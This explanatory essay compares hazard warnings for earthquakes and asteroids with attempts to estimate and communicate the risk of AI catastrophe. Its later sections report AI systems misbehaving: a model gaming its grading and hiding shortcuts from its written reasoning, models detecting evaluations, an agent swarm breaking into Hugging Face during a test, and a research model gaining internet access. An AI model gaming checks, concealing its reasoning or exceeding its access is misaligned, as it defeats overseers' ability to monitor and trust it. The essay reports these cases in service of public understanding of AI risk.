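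Japan has had a separate advisory scheme for its northern Pacific coast since December 2022. Officials issued the first advisory after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in December 2025, and the second after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026. CP24's *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega quake* (2026) reports that in April officials put the chance of a megaquake over the next week or so at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times. They said this was not a prediction, and asked residents of 182 municipalities to be better prepared while carrying on with their daily lives.

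The 1% comes from the record of earthquakes worldwide. A leaflet about the scheme from Japan's Cabinet Office also cites two local precedents. In 1963 a magnitude 8.5 earthquake struck about 18 hours after a magnitude 7.0, and in 2011 the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake came two days after a magnitude 7.3. No megaquake followed the December advisory, and officials lifted the April one after a week, according to Adnkronos' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). If the 1% is right, about 99 in 100 of these advisories will pass without a megaquake.

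ABC7's *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor* (2025) called the December advisory "mindful" compared with the 2024 one, and attributed panic buying, cancelled events and business closures to the ambiguity of the earlier advisory. The report was published too early to compare how the public reacted to the two advisories. "Panic buying" may also be an unfair term, because people who buy emergency water after an official tells them to prepare are doing roughly what the official asked.

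Officials also have to decide what to say after an earthquake that doesn't change the forecast. In November 2026 an earthquake injured 24 people in and around Aichi prefecture, and the Nankai panel found no sign that a megaquake had become more likely. According to News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* (2026), Hirata said the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake". At least in translation, his statement is an anti-alarm and goes further than the panel's finding. He immediately added that a megaquake could still happen and that people should prepare for one.

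### The asteroid that passed 1%

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers set up on a United Nations recommendation, also agreed its threshold in advance. It issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that three centres soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth in December 2032. By late January their estimates had passed 1%. NASA then notified other US agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the United Nations and the group of space agencies that plans missions to deflect asteroids.

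The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% within three days. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004%.

This rise and fall is normal for an asteroid that will miss. Astronomers start with a wide region the asteroid might pass through, and the probability of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers. As observations shrink the region, Earth covers a larger share of it, so the probability rises. Usually the region eventually shrinks enough to exclude Earth, and the probability falls to near zero. IAWN (2025) said in its first notification that the probability could reach a couple of tens of percent but would more likely drop back below 1%. Because the public knew this from the start, the later fall did not make the first notice look like a mistake.

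The 1% threshold also triggered only modest actions. It was meant to get astronomers to collect as much information as possible, according to WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032*, and at least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations. The threshold for planning on the ground is higher, at 10%, according to IAWN's steering committee (2025).

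Under the cost-loss rule, though, the probability threshold for a warning should fall as the asteroid gets bigger. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 20 metres across and injured over 1,500 people. 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across. An asteroid several kilometres across could threaten civilisation, and a 0.1% chance of that would deserve a warning much more than a 1% chance of another Chelyabinsk would.

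### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People may respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence on it comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, it found 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, other things being equal.

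Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found an effect on behaviour when they surveyed people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings. Where the share of warnings that were false was 10 percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking some protective action were about 18% lower. But residents had little idea of their county's record. Almost two thirds rated false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. A record that people don't know about seems unlikely to change their behaviour, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result, and the researchers urged significant caution.

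Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no cry-wolf effect. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point increase in the share they perceived. Perhaps people who often take shelter have more false alarms to remember. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, although 44% said it would make them more critical.

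These surveys could easily have missed a real effect of a county's record, because few respondents lived in places with accurate warnings. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. Simmons and Sutter's evidence is stronger because they counted deaths and injuries, whereas the surveys relied on what people remembered doing.

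Japanese studies of flood and rain warnings conflict too. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports that, among 997 residents of Kyushu, those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports no significant effect among 419 residents of Chiba prefecture.

An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked 354 students to decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. Anyone who salted whenever the chance of a freeze exceeded 20% would salt on many nights that did not freeze.

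PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes a study in which students received advice on whether to salt roads. Students whose advice to salt was wrong 68% of the time followed the advice less and made worse decisions than those whose advice to salt was wrong 64% of the time, though the effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms slightly below the usual rate made no significant difference, and reducing them a great deal led to worse decisions. Telling students the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

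The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and none of these studies tested warnings that are wrong 99% of the time. People in tornado country also see some warnings come true, but nobody has seen that happen with a warning of an unprecedented catastrophe. The experiment suggests that stating the probability would help. People who hear only "megaquake warning" may well think the forecaster was wrong when nothing happens, but they would have little reason to think so if they had been told the chance was 1%.

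## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to publish?

Japanese officials could put the chance of a megaquake at 1% because seismologists had counted how often megaquakes followed earlier large earthquakes around the world. Nobody can do the same for AI, since no AI catastrophe has happened. Most published estimates come from asking people for their opinion, and the answers have ranged from 0% to 100%.

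### What researchers and forecasters have said

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. According to the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one question asked for the probability, with no time limit, of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer among the 1,321 people who received this question was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of all the answers to this question ran from 0% to 70%.

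Only 15% of invited researchers took part, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the results much. A bigger problem is that the answers are three years old. The same team ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the new results as "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions) surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Panellists answered for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant (slow progress) and for one where it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). These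 are the experts' median answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives no range around these medians, but the range is probably wide. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

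Panellists thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The death toll in this question is close to the one in California's law, so the median expert thinks a catastrophe on roughly that scale is more likely than not by then.

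In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated such risks and tried to persuade each other. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (95% confidence interval 0.10% to 0.75%) and 3% among AI experts (0.49% to 10%). The institute later brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

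Some people who work on AI give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from around the time of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures cannot be averaged because they differ in the periods and conditions they cover.

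No one can tell from these estimates whether the danger is greater this month than last. The panel's 1% averages about 0.02% a month from June 2026 to the end of 2030, but most of that risk would presumably fall near the end of the period. Earthquake forecasts are useful largely because they change from week to week, and there is no equivalent for AI.

### How much the answer depends on the question

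The largest wording effect appeared among college graduates questioned as part of the 2022 tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. When the question included example odds of other rare events, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers, but nobody has run the same test on them.

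Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their question. Among researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, 47% put the chance above 10%. Among those asked only about extinction or disempowerment from humans' inability to control AI, 51% did. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second figure should have been lower. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it gives little reason to think respondents were working from a careful model.

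Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. The institute's figures for the same year were far lower, at 0.08% to 1%, but its panel was considering the deaths of over 800 million people, whereas the 272 experts could count a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe.

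Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers asked nearly the same question. People who attend a talk on extinction are not typical, but choosing experts raises a similar difficulty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. The surveys can't show whether thinking about the danger makes people realise how serious it is or whether people who already fear it spend more time thinking about it.

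AI researchers can look unworried about extinction when they are asked a different kind of question. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because someone can think extinction has a 1 in 20 chance and still worry more about fraud that is happening now.

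Even professionals can mislabel a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would eventually judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported their answers as the probability of each outcome. But a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose an answer doesn't necessarily think that answer has a 30% chance of being right. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the error.

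### How many forecasts would it take to check one?

A forecaster who says 1% and a critic who says 3% disagree by a factor of three, which could decide whether a precaution is worth taking. To find out who is right, someone has to collect many separate forecasts of 1% and count how many of the predicted events happen.

| Number of forecasts | Expected events if the chance is 1% | Expected events if it is 3% | Chance of no events if it is 1% | Chance of no events if it is 3% |
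|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 37% | 5% |
| 260 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 7% | 0.04% |

About 260 forecasts of 1% are enough for a reasonable test of whether the true rate is 1% or 3%. If the test rejects the 1% figure when six or more events occur, it has about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate forecaster and about an 80% chance of catching one whose forecasts are too low by a factor of three. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes roughly ten times as many forecasts.

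Italy's earthquake system makes a forecast for each of 8,993 cells every week. Neighbouring cells often shake together, so each week provides fewer than 8,993 independent tests, but the evidence still builds up quickly. AI forecasters have only one world to observe. If they made one forecast a year, they would need about 260 years to test their forecasts, and the AI systems at the end would have little in common with those at the start. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who initially considered annual risks of 1% and 3% equally likely would be only 55% confident in the lower figure. If the event is human extinction, nobody will survive to record that the forecast was too low.

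Seismologists can use the Gutenberg–Richter relation to estimate how often large earthquakes happen from how often small ones do, but nobody has found such a relation for AI. Data on a thousand chatbot errors may not help anyone estimate the chance that an AI system will escape human control, since the causes could be completely different.

### Hazards that people can change

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, including decisions by the people giving the estimates. A company can delay a dangerous AI model, restrict who uses it or never build it. People have no such control over earthquakes, apart from tremors set off by things like drilling and reservoirs.

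A warning can also change those decisions. An earthquake warning may save lives by getting people out of weak buildings, but it doesn't affect whether the earthquake happens. An AI warning that persuades a company to fix its model can prevent the event it warned about, and critics may then call it a false alarm. A warning could also increase the danger, for example if criminals learn from it which model is worth stealing. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters gave lower probabilities of mass death because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

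A forecaster can state the condition an estimate depends on, as Williams did when he assumed no regulation or slowdown. This makes the forecast clearer but harder to check, because his 70% estimate can't be tested if governments do regulate AI.

### What forecasters can be scored on

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to score than forecasts of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions of the longest software task AI will be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The group medians were between 3 and 4 hours, compared with AI's actual level of 1.5 hours at the time. Anyone will soon be able to check these predictions against the actual result.

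So far, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

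The 2022 tournament shows the same pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved, because superforecasters made up for their errors on AI with their forecasts on other topics. Neither group's individual forecasters were more accurate than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

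In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't support the idea that people who were right about AI progress are also right about the danger. This is unsurprising, because forecasters can extend a trend in mathematics scores, but there have been no AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. To estimate the chance that a capable model leads to mass death, they also have to judge who would misuse it, how well defences would hold and how governments would react. And when everything moves faster than expected, a person who simply guesses high on every question will look skilled.

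If progress keeps beating expectations, readers should give more weight to the rapid-progress row of the institute's table. But a good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress can't show that the 10% in that row is correct.

Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap between the two sides. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of it.

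Tests of models and records of incidents give more direct evidence. Evaluators can measure whether a model can find software flaws, or run an uplift study, which compares how well novices do a dangerous task with and without AI help. Incident databases can show whether certain failures are becoming more common. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of each. A test can show that an ability exists but not how often anyone will use it to cause harm, and some models may detect that they are being tested. Incident counts depend on who reports, so a rise could simply mean that people have started looking for incidents. Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part.

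### Building a probability out of smaller ones

Researchers use quantitative risk modelling to try to turn this evidence into a probability. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to describe how it works. Modellers write down the steps from a dangerous ability to harm, then estimate how often someone would attempt them, how likely they are to complete each one and how much damage they would do. They use past attacks as a baseline where they can, and ask experts how much a given test score should raise each estimate. A computer then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total risk.

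Modest errors in estimating each step of an attack can produce a huge error in the total probability. In an invented example, 25 groups a year attempt a devastating attack that has four steps, with success rates of 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Each attempt has a 0.04% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If AI doubles the success rate at every step, the total rises to about 15%. If experts had set every original rate at twice its true value, the true total would be about 0.06%, not 1%.

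The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. If a tenth of groups can make a weapon and a tenth can deliver it, only 1% can do both if the skills are unrelated, but 10% can if the same groups have both. AI may well make it more common for the same groups to have both, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence. Modelling the links is a lot of work, since ten parameters have 45 pairs. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how each factor affects others, can represent such links but handle feedback poorly, such as when defenders change their methods after each attack.

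Risk estimates also include only the paths to catastrophe that modellers have thought of. Workshop participants said that many estimates may therefore be lower limits, which makes them a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe. The estimates cover loss of control least well, because there are no past cases to suggest what the paths look like.

The deepest problem is that AI risk models are hard to validate. Modellers can check a flood model against flood records, but an AI risk model is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against uplift studies, and comparing several models built on different assumptions. Agreement between the models would increase confidence in their estimates, but by less if the modellers had consulted the same experts.

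Nuclear engineers faced a milder version of this problem, because they had data on how often parts such as valves fail. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a major reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved the kind of small leak and human error that the study had identified as important. The analysis was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the overall risk.

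### Publish the numbers or withhold them?

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys that ask researchers for the probability of a catastrophe hide how uncertain and varied their views are. They also object to treating AI researchers as if building a technology gave them special knowledge of its future. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the Grace survey because he thought many of its questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A critic could go further and argue that nobody should publish numbers this unreliable.

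There is some evidence that weak estimates get repeated once they are published. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published human estimates rather than producing independent ones. Someone who asks several chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts agree on 10%.

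Withholding survey results would not stop people such as Hubinger, Irving and Williams from making claims, and readers would have no survey to compare those claims with. Other speakers would resort to vague terms such as "could" and "serious risk". Researchers who analysed hundreds of thousands of forecasts about world politics found that replacing numbers with phrases made the forecasts less accurate. One of them, Jeffrey Friedman, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that numbers helped especially with very rare events. Those forecasters could learn from their results, so the finding may not apply to people estimating a catastrophe that has never happened. Still, readers are less likely to mistake "a median of 5%, with answers from 0% to 100%" for knowledge than a phrase such as "serious risk".

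I think this favours publishing the estimates as opinions, always with the question, the date, the people asked and the spread.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not good enough to trigger action automatically, as a 1% estimate does for asteroids. The worried forecasters' estimate of 20% would trigger a rule requiring action at 1%, but the sceptics' 0.12% would not, so whoever chose the forecasters would in effect decide whether to act.

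For some decisions, the disagreement matters little. On the earlier figures, a $1 trillion precaution that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth its cost if that risk were above 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%. Even the sceptics' estimate is nearly five times that. They could reasonably doubt that any precaution would work so well, but people can study how well a precaution works without waiting for a catastrophe.

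## How do AI companies, their staff and outside evaluators warn the public?

Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but many people who have worked with the newest models say publicly that they are worried. The companies that build the models hold nearly all the evidence. Employees see part of it, and private evaluators see what the companies agree to show them.

### From test results to a public rating

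A company with a leading AI model has the model's training records, safety test results and logs of user requests. It can't turn these into a trustworthy probability of disaster, so it publishes a judgement of what the model can do. The company first writes a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. It usually describes the tests and its conclusion in a safety report when it releases the model.

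OpenAI now gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its top rating, "Critical", for cyberattacks. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model was "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so it may not have judged these models by the 2025 wording. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models with their safeguards off and wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that its results supported the rating.

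In the seismologists' terms, "Critical" describes a hazard, not a risk. GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public, so OpenAI presumably thinks its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't check that from the rating alone.

Anthropic has sometimes acted without being sure that a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This fits the cost-loss rule, since the burden of extra safeguards is small compared with the harm of an engineered epidemic. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Most customers will become aware that the company considers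 some uses dangerous only when the product refuses a request.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, so that a model gets closer study before it reaches that level. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google said the model had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training. Google also admitted that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for taking shortcuts that it mentioned in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Outsiders would probably never have learned this if Google had not published it.

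These reports are only as informative as the frameworks behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

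The companies scored lowest in areas that matter greatly for public warnings. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words nobody can measure, such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. California at least tied its alert levels for the San Andreas fault to numbers, so anyone could see when the state's experts had reached a given level.

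Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade him.

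### The September 2026 warnings

Company leaders also warn the public directly, in essays and speeches that follow no framework. The largest burst of such warnings began on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when an employee, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve itself. He added that people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

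Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied publicly that Coxon was right and, in the same post, put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from people like Hubinger more shocking than the resignation, because Newport had heard such claims from former employees before, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic.

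That Saturday, Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei thought a more capable swarm that was similarly prone to misbehaving could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

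The 6 to 12 months refer to when a swarm might become able to do this. Amodei did not estimate how likely a company was to build one with the same faults, or how likely it would then be to attack. Those conditions are easily lost when others repeat the warning. TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026), included none of them.

Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators and said Anthropic would do so at once. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, backed the call for a slowdown.

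On 23 September, Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), he and Amodei had by then said in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations that the leading American models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release.

President Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Many people will have taken "HOAX" to mean that they need not worry.

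### What do the companies gain by warning?

Critics pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. When an AI company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic suggested a slowdown days after filing confidentially for a stock listing, and that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

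Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Anthropic's leader, Amodei, that a commercial race makes the danger worse. But Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that binds every company could help whichever one is ahead.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That weakens the suspicion that the company invented its fears to sell shares, although a sincere warning can still be good for business. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited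 internet access. Pausing training sets a company back, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech, but OpenAI was responding to its own failure.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the discussion had returned to existential risk at the expense of existing dangers, including military AI systems that people already use to kill. The companies' replies did not address this objection. Amodei's essay did mention cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as well as extinction. Researchers could measure whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from military AI, but Shoker offered no evidence that they do.

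Other critics wanted a stronger warning. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, pointed to Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. If she is right, commercial pressure may be making company leaders understate the danger. A company head who could lose a lot from regulation and gain a lot from investors has reasons both to overstate the danger and to understate it, so readers can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that the true risk is lower than he says.

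### What employees know, and what speaking costs them

Employees can see unreleased models, internal test results and what their colleagues say in private, though often only for their own projects. They are generally free to give an opinion about the danger but not to publish confidential evidence for it. Whistleblower laws now make some exceptions.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after journalists reported them.

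The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
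- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the most ambitious because it would have given individual employees some power to publish evidence as well as opinions. It would also have let each employee decide when the other channels had failed.

Coxon's warning relied mostly on opinion. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. He also said that models detect when people are testing them and reason about it, which evaluators had already reported. His audience learned that someone who had worked at both companies was very worried, but got little new evidence about why.

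He did give up shares in Anthropic by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but a warning that both companies are reckless seems unlikely to be an attempt to raise their value. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but very weak evidence that he was right, since people can be sincerely mistaken, as many amateur earthquake predictors are.

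Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following day. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. The main differences this time were the reach of the message and a more receptive political climate. The size of the audience for an employee's warning is therefore a very poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

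Employees take less personal risk when they speak in large numbers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said there was "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included company leaders such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

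The best-known joint warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and many academics signed it, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

Neither joint statement gives a probability or a time frame. This makes it easier to collect signatures, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% this century can sign the same statement as someone who puts it at 50% this decade. A long list of names shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, but not how large they think it is. The 1,171 signatures are also not all independent assessments, because people at the same few companies share much of their evidence and hear the same arguments.

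### How outside evaluators get in

Private evaluators can test a released model as any customer can, but they need the company's permission to examine unreleased models, training methods or internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, received unusually deep access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

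Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could instead examine this information in private and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication. But it can require METR to remove non-public information, and this power turned out to be substantial.

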